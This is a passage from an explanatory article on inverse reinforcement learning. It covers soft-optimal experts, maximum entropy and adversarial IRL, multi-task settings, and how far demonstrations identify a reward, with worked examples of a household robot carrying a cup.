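# Inferring a reward function from a few expert demonstrations in multi-task reinforcement learning

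## How a reward can be learned from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert who already acts well. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each action available in each state of the world. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes this rule, and an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In IRL, the rule is unknown, and the goal is to find one that would explain the expert's behaviour.

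Suppose a person twice shows a household robot how to carry a full cup from the kitchen to a bedroom. Both times she takes the bare corridor rather than crossing the living-room rug, keeps the cup level and slows down near the dog. The robot must then do the same job in an unfamiliar house. The rooms are laid out differently there, so her recorded movements are of little use. It would help to know what she cared about, such as keeping the cup level, avoiding the rug, taking care near the dog and perhaps saving time. Two demonstrations provide only part of this information, and the methods in this field differ mainly in where they get the rest, which may be from other tasks, other environments or earlier training.

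### Written rewards, copied policies and learned rewards

A programmer could try to write the cup-carrying reward directly. If the robot earns a reward only for delivering the cup, and starts out moving at random, it may never earn one and so never learn. If the programmer adds points for getting closer to the bedroom, the robot may hurry and spill. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the reward for a robot cleaning a house with children in it has to balance several concerns and also give enough guidance along the way for learning to get started. Camera input makes the reward harder to write because it must then be computed from pixels. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even putting a peg in a hole has a non-trivial reward function when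 the robot works from images. These are engineers' arguments that writing rewards is hard, and neither work measures how often hand-written rewards go wrong.

The obvious alternative to learning a reward is imitation learning, which learns the expert's policy (her rule for choosing actions) directly. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state, without assuming that she was pursuing a goal. However, a cloned policy has no basis for choosing actions in situations unlike the recorded ones. A reward can still rank outcomes in those situations, and the robot can use it to plan or practise.

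Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested this difference in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. They learned from demonstrations of the ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) had been near-optimal on the intact body, but it failed to move the damaged ant forwards and scored −58.8 on average over five runs. A new policy, trained in the damaged body on a reward learned from the same kind of demonstrations, turned the ant to face forwards and crawled on the hind legs, scoring 130.3. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward was still missing a good deal.

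The reward-learning method loses its advantage on the undamaged ant. With 50 demonstrations each, it scored 1,238.6 there and GAIL scored 1,358.7; on another simulated runner, the half-cheetah, it scored higher, with 1,839.8 against GAIL's 1,642.8. Learning a reward helps when the environment changes, but it requires a second round of training in the new environment.

In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) report that the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, far more data than a few demonstrations provide, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

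### The decision process and the soft-optimal expert

Nearly all of this work models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) for the next state s′, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The environment is everything except the reward, and a task is one reward function for the agent to pursue in that environment.

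A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, where the return is the discounted sum r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in that state. For an optimal agent, these satisfy the Bellman equations: Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and V(s) equals the largest Q(s, a) over all actions.

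A perfectly optimal agent is a poor model of a person, because people make mistakes. If an expert steps on the rug once by mistake, assuming she is optimal rules out every reward under which that step was a mistake, and sometimes only trivial rewards remain. The usual remedy is to assume a soft-optimal expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus for the entropy of her policy, −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). This entropy is large when she spreads her choices across actions and zero when she always takes the same action in a given state.

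Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short derivation of what follows. In a given state the expert picks probabilities π(a|s) to maximise Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a) plus the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero, with the condition that the probabilities sum to one, makes each probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). Putting that back into the objective gives the value of the state. The results are the soft Bellman equations and the soft-optimal policy:

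Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

An action whose Q is higher by 1 is e (about 2.7) times as likely. The log-sum-exp in the second line is a smoothed maximum, which is at least the largest Q and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Starting from any guess and substituting repeatedly converges to the solution, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The size of the reward now matters too, because multiplying every reward by ten makes the same expert nearly deterministic. A large learned reward therefore implies that she acts consistently.

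Economists reached the same equations in a different way. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the decision maker always takes the best option, but her payoff includes random shocks that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that, with shocks of a suitable distribution and scale, the two models produce identical behaviour. If the person with the cup crosses the rug one day, she may have made a mistake, or the dog may have been lying in the corridor, undetected by any sensor. An observer cannot tell which happened from records of states and actions, however many there are.

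### From Russell's question to maximum entropy

In 1998 Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem of determining the reward an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour, its sensory inputs and a model of its physical surroundings. Andrew Ng and Russell proposed algorithms for this problem in 2000. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell therefore preferred a reward under which the expert outperforms every alternative policy by a wide margin. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng focused instead on finding policies that match the expert's total for each feature, where a feature is a measurable property of a situation, such as "on the rug".

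Margin-based methods suit an expert whose behaviour is clearly the best. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected that real demonstrations are noisy and that any list of features leaves out something the expert cared about. Their maximum entropy IRL, from 2008, selects the distribution over behaviour with the highest entropy among all those that match the expert's feature totals. The probability of each trajectory, or sequence of states and actions, is then proportional to the exponential of its return. Ziebart's group applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, according to Rawat and Rust, correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes in data held back from training.

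That formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with a small example from Ziebart's thesis, in which an agent can take a long safe path or a shortcut that may end badly. Multiplying the formula by the transition probabilities assigns a high probability to trajectories where the shortcut succeeds, because their return is high, as though the agent could influence whether it succeeds. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the expert's choices, conditioning each choice on the information available at the time. Its solution is exactly the soft-optimal policy above. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to games with so many players that each responds to the population as a whole.

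### The gradient, and one update by hand

Take a reward that is linear in features, r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), where φ lists the features and θ their unknown weights. Maximum causal entropy IRL picks the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the log-likelihood of a demonstration is the sum of these differences along the way, each discounted by γᵗ, plus terms that do not depend on θ. Now replace Q by r + γ E[V(s′)]. The value of each later state enters once with a plus sign, as the future of the step before, and once with a minus sign, as its own V. The two cancel, and what remains is

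log-likelihood = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) − V(s₀) + constant.

The sum rises when the reward favours what the expert did. The term V(s₀) rises when the reward favours anything at all that a soft-optimal agent could reach, so subtracting it stops the method from simply raising every reward. The derivative of V(s₀) with respect to θ turns out to be the discounted total of each feature that the current model expects to meet. Hence

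gradient = expert's feature counts − model's expected feature counts.

If every state-action pair has a feature of its own, these are visit counts. The method raises the reward where the expert goes more often than the model and lowers it where the model goes more often than the expert. Where the counts agree, it stops. (Xu and colleagues write the same quantity as the gradient of a loss, which reverses the sign.)

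The cancellation can fail when data are scarce, because E[V(s′)] averages over all the states that might come next, whereas a demonstration contains only the one that did. The two are the same in a deterministic environment. In a stochastic environment, the cancellation requires demonstrations in which the possible outcomes occur in their true proportions. Gleave and Toyer accept it as an approximation for sufficiently large datasets, but two trips across a slippery floor are too few.

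In this example update, the kitchen has two exits. Both lead to the bedroom, one over the bare floor of the corridor and the other over the living-room rug. The two weights, "bare floor" and "rug", start at 0, and γ is 1.

1. Working backwards from the bedroom, both exits have Q = 0. So V(kitchen) = log 2 ≈ 0.69, and each exit has probability exp(0 − 0.69) = 0.5.
2. Working forwards, the model expects half a visit to the bare floor and half a visit to the rug. The expert averaged one and zero.
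3. The gradient is +0.5 for bare floor and −0.5 for rug. With a step size of 1 the weights become 0.5 and −0.5.

With these weights, the corridor has probability 0.73. The next gradient is therefore smaller, about 0.27 in size for each weight. It changes the weights to 0.77 and −0.77, which raises the probability to 0.82. Because the weights are for kinds of floor rather than particular rooms, the robot can use them in another house.

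The updates never end on their own, though. Both demonstrations used the corridor, but the model always gives the rug some probability, so the gap between the weights keeps widening. Training therefore needs a limit, such as a penalty on large weights or a fixed number of steps. The robot also can't learn from these demonstrations that the floor was the reason for choosing the corridor. A feature "well lit" that only the corridor has would receive exactly the same updates as "bare floor".

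### Adversarial IRL

The procedure just described needs the transition probabilities, a list of states short enough to sweep through, and features that somebody has chosen well. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that for many tasks finding the features may be most of the work. A robot with cameras and jointed arms has none of the three. Adversarial IRL, the method Fu and colleagues used on the ant, puts neural networks and sampled behaviour in their place. It alternates between training a classifier and training the agent:

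1. Run the agent's current policy and record what it does.
2. Train the classifier to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's.
3. Turn the classifier's output into a reward.
4. Improve the agent's policy on that reward with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then start again.

The classifier has a prescribed form. Its estimate that a pair came from the expert is

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

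where f is a neural network and π(a|s) is the agent's own probability of the action, which is known. Only f is learned. The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). Averaged over the agent's behaviour, the second part is the entropy bonus, so the agent is solving the soft-optimal problem with f as its reward.

Suppose the expert and the agent reach a doorway equally often, and the expert turns left there with probability 0.8 and the agent with probability 0.2. The best classifier gives a left turn a D of 0.8, and the agent's reward for turning left is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4. As the agent turns left more often, the reward falls, reaching zero when the two probabilities are equal.

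Training the classifier raises f on the expert's data and lowers it on the agent's. Fu and colleagues show that this matches a sample estimate of the earlier maximum entropy gradient when the agent's policy is optimal for the current f. In practice the policy is only partly optimal, because the agent gets limited training between classifier updates.

GAIL uses the same adversarial training, but its classifier has no special form. In both methods, the classifier outputs one half everywhere once the agent matches the expert. No reward can then be recovered from GAIL's classifier, whereas in adversarial IRL f equals log π(a|s) for the expert's policy, which is Q(s, a) − V(s). This is a valid reward but a limited one, since it scores each action by how likely the expert was to take it in the training environment. Fu and colleagues tested this in a small maze whose wall they moved after training.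 With rewards learned in this basic form, the agent followed the old route, which was now blocked. It reached the goal consistently with a variant that uses a reward term depending only on the state and a second network to absorb the rest. The same variant produced the ant's crawl.

Adversarial training is also less reliable than these results suggest. Gleave and Habryka tested the single-task method on modified versions of common simulated robotics tasks, and it performed poorly even with plenty of demonstrations. They suspect that it performs poorly when several very different ways of acting are equally good.

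### Three settings that share a name

Work on learning from more than one source of demonstrations often goes under the label "multi-task", which covers problems with different unknowns.

| Setting | What stays the same | What changes | With the household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tasks in one environment | States, actions and dynamics | The reward | One house; demonstrations of carrying cups, collecting laundry and feeding the dog |
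| One task in many environments | The reward | The dynamics | Cup-carrying, demonstrated in several houses |
| A new task after training on others | The distribution that tasks come from | The reward, and in some work the environment | Training on a hundred chores, then two demonstrations of another chore |

When one environment has many tasks, each task has its own unknown reward, and demonstrations of a laundry task help with a cup task only if the two rewards are similar. Gleave and Habryka note that if the rewards are unrelated, no method does better than solving each task separately. They tested their method on three closely related rewards in a 9 × 9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. The rewards differed only in the values they gave gold and silver. Given 1,000 demonstrations for each of two tasks, the method found a near-optimal policy for the third from two demonstrations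 in all five runs, while inverse reinforcement learning on the third task alone needed at least 50 even in its best run. With no demonstration of the target task, the method failed on two of the three rewards, so the one or two demonstrations of that task supplied information that the other tasks could not. People who do nominally the same chore in different ways also present a multi-task problem, because each has a different reward.

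When the task stays the same across many environments, there is only one reward to infer, and demonstrations in each new environment test it under different conditions. For example, if a person avoids the rug in a house with a short corridor and also in a house with a long one, her behavior shows that distance was not her reason, which more demonstrations in the first house could not have shown.

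Xu and colleagues use meta-learning to infer a reward for a new task from a few demonstrations, after training on other tasks. They split the demonstrations of each training task in two, adjust a reward network with a few gradient steps on one part, and score the adjusted network on the other. Training changes the network's starting weights to improve these scores. The starting weights matter only as a prior, an assumption made before seeing the new demonstrations about which rewards are likely. The method assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones, which may not hold if, for example, a robot trained on chores is shown how to help a patient out of bed.

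The robot with the cup has two demonstrations from one house and must act in another, where it has none. It must therefore infer a good reward from little data, and that reward must still work when the environment changes. Neither experiment tested both requirements together. Gleave and Habryka kept the grid the same throughout, and Fu and colleagues changed the ant's body but taught it only one task.

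## What perfect knowledge of an expert's behaviour leaves undetermined

Suppose the robot had enough data to calculate exactly how often the person with the cup takes each action in each state, and where each action leads. It still could not work out her reward function, because many different reward functions would produce the same behaviour.

Many reward functions can fit the same expert behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest example is a constant reward, such as zero, which makes every policy optimal. A reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for anything else also always fits, but it reproduces the behaviour without explaining it.

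Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the constant reward makes the problem look worse than it is. A soft-optimal expert with a constant reward maximises only the entropy bonus, so if every state offers the same number of actions, she chooses among them with equal probability. If she favours the corridor over the rug, a constant reward no longer fits her behaviour. The objection is sound, but it rules out only the most trivial candidate rewards.

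### One reward for every value function

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly which rewards remain. They give the entropy bonus a weight λ, so that a soft-optimal expert takes an action with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Setting λ to 1 gives the formulas above, and a larger λ makes her choices more even. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Their first theorem is that exactly one reward function has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its value function:

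r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Half of the proof only requires rearranging equations. For a soft-optimal expert, λ log π(a|s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q(s, a) with r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] and solving for r gives the formula, with the expert's true value function V in place of v. So every reward that fits the expert's policy has this form.

The other half shows that v can be any function. If we build r from an arbitrary v and substitute v into the soft Bellman equations as the value function, the terms in E[v(s′)] cancel, leaving Q(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The smoothed maximum of Q(s, a) over the actions is v(s) plus λ times the logarithm of the summed probabilities. The probabilities sum to one, so the logarithm is zero and the smoothed maximum is v(s), which means v solves the equations.

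To show that no other solution exists, Cao and colleagues consider the state where the true value function exceeds v by the most. The excess there is at most γ times the largest excess at any state, which is the same quantity. Since γ is below 1, this excess cannot be positive. The same argument at the state where the excess is smallest shows that it cannot be negative, so the two functions are equal.

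Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. In a house with 100 states and four actions in each, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300, because the four probabilities in each state sum to one, so three determine the fourth. The missing 100 numbers are the values v, one per state. Further observation cannot supply them, because her choices in the kitchen show how much better the corridor is than the rug, counting everything that follows, but not how much of that difference she gains immediately and how much later.

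### Two rewards for the same behaviour

For example, suppose an environment has two states, and in each the expert can stay or move to the other state, with deterministic transitions. She picks each action half the time, γ is 0.5 and λ is 1. Since the logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693, choosing v = (0, 0) gives both actions in both states a reward of −0.693. Choosing v = (0, 10), which makes state 2 worth 10 more than state 1, gives the rewards in the third column.

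| State and action | Reward with v = (0, 0) | Reward with v = (0, 10) | γ × value of next state, with v = (0, 10) | Q, with v = (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| State 1, move | −0.693 | −5.693 | 5 | −0.693 |
| State 2, stay | −0.693 | 4.307 | 5 | 9.307 |
| State 2, move | −0.693 | 9.307 | 0 | 9.307 |

With the first reward, every Q is −0.693, so the expert chooses evenly between the two actions. The value of each state is log(2 × 0.5) = 0, which matches the chosen v. With the second reward, both actions have a Q of −0.693 in state 1 and 9.307 in state 2, so she again chooses evenly in each state. The values are −0.693 + 0.693 = 0 and 9.307 + 0.693 = 10, which also match the chosen v.

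Under the second reward, state 2 is valuable, but moving there from state 1 gives 5 less reward than staying, which exactly offsets the discounted value of arriving. Leaving state 2 gives 5 more reward than remaining, which offsets the loss of that value. Choosing v = (0, −10) instead would make state 2 a place to avoid without changing what she does. An observer who knows her policy perfectly therefore can't tell which of the two states she would rather be in.

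### Potential shaping

Programmers first found this freedom useful for giving a robot bonuses for progress during training, such as points for getting closer to the bedroom, without changing which policy is best. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to do this. The programmer can choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the later potentials cancel, as the values did in the log-likelihood, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The robot cannot influence this term, so it gains nothing by pacing back and forth outside the bedroom door. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe. Any other change may make the resulting policy suboptimal, unless the programmer knows enough about the environment to rule this out.

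Two rewards from Cao and colleagues' formula differ by a shaping term, averaged over the possible next states. In the example, a potential of 0 in state 1 and −10 in state 2 turns the first reward into the second. Kang explains that shaping cannot change the expert's behaviour because it shifts Q(s, a) by the same amount for every action in a state, and the soft-optimal probabilities depend only on differences in Q between actions. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving the converse in 2002, that in dynamic discrete choice models two rewards with the same choice probabilities always differ by a shaping term.

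The expert's behaviour leaves the reward even less determined if the reward can depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Suppose a step on a slippery tile spills the tea half the time. A reward of 3 for a dry crossing and −3 for a spill averages to 0, so it leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 0 for both outcomes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this change S′-redistribution. It is not possible when the reward depends only on the state and action, as in Cao and colleagues' theorem.

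This ambiguity doesn't matter as long as the robot stays in the same house. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, which is the negative of the average potential of the starting states. In the two-state example, if the entropy bonus is left out, an agent that starts in state 2 earns −1.386 with the first reward and 8.614 with the second, whether it always stays or always moves. All the rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert therefore rank every pair of policies the same way in the environment where she acted, but they can rank them differently once the dynamics change.

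### Why a flawless expert is less informative

An exactly optimal expert reveals much less about the reward than a soft-optimal one, because her choices give inequalities rather than equations. Each choice shows only that no other action has a higher Q. For a reward that depends only on the state, Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive Ng and Russell's version of this condition, in which the expected value of the next state must be at least as high under her action as under any alternative.

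If the expert always avoids the rug, crossing it might be worse than taking the corridor by 0.01 or by 1,000. If she is soft-optimal with λ = 1, we can infer the difference from how often she crosses it. If she crosses on one trip in fifty, the corridor's Q must be higher by log 49, or about 3.9.

Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition. Every reward that fits an optimal expert has the form

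r(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γ E[Ψ(s′)] − gap(s, a),

where Ψ is any function of the state, and the gap is zero for the optimal actions and any positive number for the rest. In the house with 400 reward numbers and a single best action in each state, Ψ accounts for 100 free numbers and the gaps for the other 300. Her policy excludes many rewards, but the observer cannot calculate even one difference between two actions from it.

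The expert's behaviour also doesn't determine the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. A soft-optimal expert's consistency does reveal the scale, but only in units of λ. An expert with twice the reward and twice the λ would behave identically, so an observer who doesn't know λ has to set λ by convention, usually to 1.

The condition also assumes that an expert with several equally good actions uses all of them. If she sticks to one out of habit, the observer cannot tell whether the others are worse or just as good, and the constant reward fits again. Recordings also omit the states that an optimal expert never enters. The reward there can be almost anything, provided it doesn't make a detour into them worthwhile. A soft-optimal expert eventually tries every action and so visits every reachable state.

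All of the extra information comes from assuming that mistakes become rarer at a known rate as they lose more reward. Skalse and colleagues find the same remaining ambiguity for a Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of the ordinary optimal Q instead of the soft one. In both cases the observer has to know which rule the expert follows, and people may follow neither.

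### Which data suffice for which use

Skalse and colleagues extend this analysis from experts to other kinds of feedback. They treat a data source as a function that turns a reward into data, and ask which changes to the reward leave the data unchanged. They also ask which changes leave the result of each intended use unchanged. A data source is sufficient for a use if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in that use. In some of their sources, a person compares two recordings and either always prefers the one with the higher return or sometimes errs, more often when the returns are close.

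| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The policy of a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational expert | Shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Recordings of such an expert | The same, plus rewards for steps that nobody can reach |
| The policy of an optimal expert who uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Recordings of that optimal expert | The same, plus most of the reward in states she never visits |
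| Error-prone comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with one common potential for all starting states; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Error-prone comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps only |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments much more |

Errors are informative here too. A fragment can be as short as a single step, and the person can compare it with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. The odds that she prefers the step then give its reward exactly. A person who never errs gives only an ordering. She may prefer a quick trip to a slow one and a slow trip to a spill, but that ordering doesn't show whether she would risk a spill for the chance of a quick trip.

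Recordings of any of the three kinds of expert are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment, and so are error-prone comparisons. Error-free comparisons can fail when outcomes are uncertain, for the reason just given. Recordings of an optimal expert are not enough to predict a soft-optimal one, because they leave the gaps unknown. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a very wide range of data sources is too ambiguous for use in a different environment.

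They also warn that reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy, so agreement about the best policy may not be enough for the first of these uses. A reward learned from an optimal expert's data might set a penalty of 0.01 for crossing the rug when the true penalty is 1,000. A fully trained robot would avoid the rug under either reward, but a half-trained one might accept the small penalty to save time. A soft-optimal expert's data avoid this problem in her own house, because every reward that fits them ranks all policies in the same order.

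Combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each excludes some reward that the other allows. Exact Q-values and the exact returns of whole trajectories are such a pair, because Q-values don't change under S′-redistribution and returns don't change under some shaping. However, most sources from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues expect data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity more.

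### The argument that the problem is ill-posed

Writers on IRL often call it ill-posed, meaning that the question has no single answer. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The observer's evidence consists of the expert's policy and the environment in which she acted.
2. If two rewards lead to the same policy, this evidence supports them equally.
3. For any policy, many substantially different rewards lead to it.
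4. The observer needs to know which of these rewards is the expert's own.
5. The evidence therefore cannot give the observer what he needs.

Premise 3 has been proved for experts who discount future rewards and have no fixed end, but it can be false when there is a deadline. If the expert in the two-state example has one step left and gets no reward for where she finishes, only immediate rewards count. With the first reward, she still chooses evenly. With the second, she stays in state 1 and leaves state 2, each with probability 0.993, because each of those actions has a reward 5 higher than its alternative. Her behaviour one step earlier, when the next state still matters, shows how the two states compare. Together, the two steps determine the reward up to an added constant.

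Kim and colleagues proved results of this kind for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended them to random outcomes. If the expert can stay in the starting state and can reach every other state within d steps, a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough in a deterministic environment. However, the reward must not change over time, and the observer must know both the deadline and the value of the final state, which someone demonstrating a task like carrying tea to a bedroom rarely provides.

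Whether premise 4 is true depends on what the reward is used for. It is false if the aim is to reproduce a soft-optimal expert's behaviour in her own house, because every reward that fits her behaviour will reproduce it. Cao and colleagues defend the premise for predictions about changed circumstances. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the policies they face change. A model of the old rule then fails, and a forecaster has to know what people were trying to achieve.

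Premise 2 is correct about the evidence alone, but an observer may have other grounds for preferring one reward to another. For example, no one would suppose that a person carrying tea wants to be rewarded for entering one room and penalised for leaving it. Most replies to the argument rely on such outside assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2024), however, write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that completely removing the ambiguity will never be realistic, "except possibly in very narrow domains".

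### Choosing a reward, or declining to choose

Ng and Russell themselves dealt with this ambiguity by picking the reward with the widest margin between the expert's policy and its competitors. The size of rewards has to be limited, because multiplying them all by ten would otherwise widen the margin. If the expert always avoids the rug, this rule favours a heavy penalty for crossing it, as if her preferences were as clear-cut as the limit allows, although a slight dislike would explain her behaviour equally well.

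Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer described in 2022 as the most popular formulation, uses entropy to select a policy. More than one reward can produce that policy, and the one the method returns depends on its starting weights. Suppose each state-action pair in the two-state example has its own weight, and all weights start at zero. The model then already chooses evenly, its visit counts match the expert's, and the method returns a reward of zero everywhere. If the weights started at the second reward in the table, the method would return that reward instead. A penalty on large weights removes this dependence on the starting point, but only by assuming that small rewards are more likely to be true.

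The older formula makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its return. Cao and colleagues argue that this involves a stronger assumption, because it amounts to treating the value function as constant, as if the expert considered only each action's immediate reward. In the example, this assumption selects the first reward, up to an added constant.

Economists usually normalise instead. Following Magnac and Thesmar, they choose one action in each state, called the anchor, and set its reward to zero. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model's specification. Kang shows that this is enough to determine everything else. With λ = 1, the formula for r at the anchor action becomes

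V(s) = γ E[V(s′)] − log π(anchor|s),

where s′ is the state that follows the anchor. This equation has a unique solution, and V then gives the rewards of all the other actions.

Using "stay" as the anchor in the two-state example sets the reward for staying to zero in both states. Both values are then 1.386, and the reward for moving is also zero. If the expert's real reward were the second one in the table, this answer would be wrong, because her reward for staying in state 2 would be 4.307, but her behaviour would not reveal the error. An observer who knew the true rewards for staying, −0.693 and 4.307, could use them instead of the zeros and recover the second reward exactly. Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it excludes no behaviour. But an observer who wants to predict what she would do elsewhere makes a factual claim about her when he sets the anchor's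 value, and he needs a source for that claim.

Restricting the form of the reward is more demanding. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If there are a hundred states but only two weights, one for each kind of floor, few shaping terms can be written as such a sum, so most of the ambiguity disappears. However, Ziebart objects that any list of features leaves something out.

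A common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state example, both actions in a state must then have the same reward. For the expert who chooses evenly, this forces v(1) = v(2), so only constant rewards are consistent with the behaviour. For an expert who stays in state 1 with probability 0.8, the odds are four to one, so γ times the difference in value is log 4, or 1.386, and the reward in state 1 must be 2.77 higher than in state 2.

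The observer can partly test this assumption. A state-only reward gives the expert the same reasons to end up in state 1 wherever she starts, so she must also leave state 2 with probability 0.8. If she leaves it with probability 0.6, no state-only reward fits, and perhaps she cares which state she is in but also dislikes moving. The restriction also works only if her actions affect where she goes. Kang's exact condition is that only constant potentials have a shaping term that is the same for every action in a state.

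The remaining option is to keep every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. Many papers call this compatible set the feasible set. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) credits the idea to Metelli and colleagues (2021). This approach assumes only that the model of the expert is correct. A version for imperfect experts keeps every reward under which the expert's return falls short of the best possible return by an amount within a known range.

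When the states are few enough to list, algorithms can estimate the set with a number of samples that grows at most with the square of the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can do this efficiently for large state spaces without further assumptions, even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They propose instead to grade each reward by how far the expert's return falls short of the best possible return under that reward. The zero reward still gets a perfect grade, because every policy's return under it is zero.

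A robot that keeps the whole set of rewards consistent with the person's behaviour must also decide how to act on it. In the house where she gave her demonstrations, it can copy her policy and needs no reward. In a new house, rewards from the set may call for different policies, as Lazzati and Metelli note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, and the robot can follow only one.

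## How other environments identify a reward and limit its transfer

Watching the same person in a second house can rule out some of the rewards that fit her behaviour in the first, because the reward has to explain what she does in both. For a soft-optimal expert, we can use linear algebra to find exactly which rewards remain and whether the differences between them matter in a third house, where the robot has to work.

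### The ambiguity as a linear space

In one environment, any two rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert differ by a shaping term, v(s) − γ E[v(s′)], for some function v of the state. Sums and multiples of shaping terms are also shaping terms, so they form a linear space with one dimension per state. In the house with 100 states and 400 reward numbers, the rewards that fit the expert form a flat 100-dimensional slice of a 400-dimensional space, and this slice contains the true reward.

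The expert's policy determines where the slice lies, but the slice's directions depend only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. An observer can therefore work out those directions before seeing any demonstrations.

The second house has its own slice, usually with different directions. If she pursues the same reward in both houses, the true reward lies in both slices, and any other reward in both must differ from it by a shaping term that is valid in both houses. Constants meet this condition whatever the transitions are, because setting v to c/(1 − γ) in every state gives a shaping term of c for every action. The reward can therefore be identified at best up to an added constant, which affects no choice when the task has no fixed end.

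### The two-state example with one exit blocked

In the two-state example, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the expert was equally likely to stay or move under either of two rewards. The first reward was the same for every action. In state 1, the second reward was 5 lower for moving than for staying, and in state 2 it was 5 higher for moving.

Suppose someone blocks the exit from state 2. The expert can still choose "move" there and still gets the reward for choosing it, but she stays in state 2.

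Under the first reward, she still chooses evenly. Under the second, both actions in state 2 now lead to the same place, so only the immediate rewards matter. The reward for moving is 5 higher than for staying, so she is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to move. Because she can now receive the reward of 9.307 for moving at every step, the value of state 2 rises from 10 to 18.63. This also changes her choice in state 1, where moving has a Q of −5.693 + 0.5 × 18.63 = 3.62 and staying has a Q of 1.16.

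| Probability of choosing "move" | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment, state 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Original environment, state 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exit blocked, state 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Exit blocked, state 2 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

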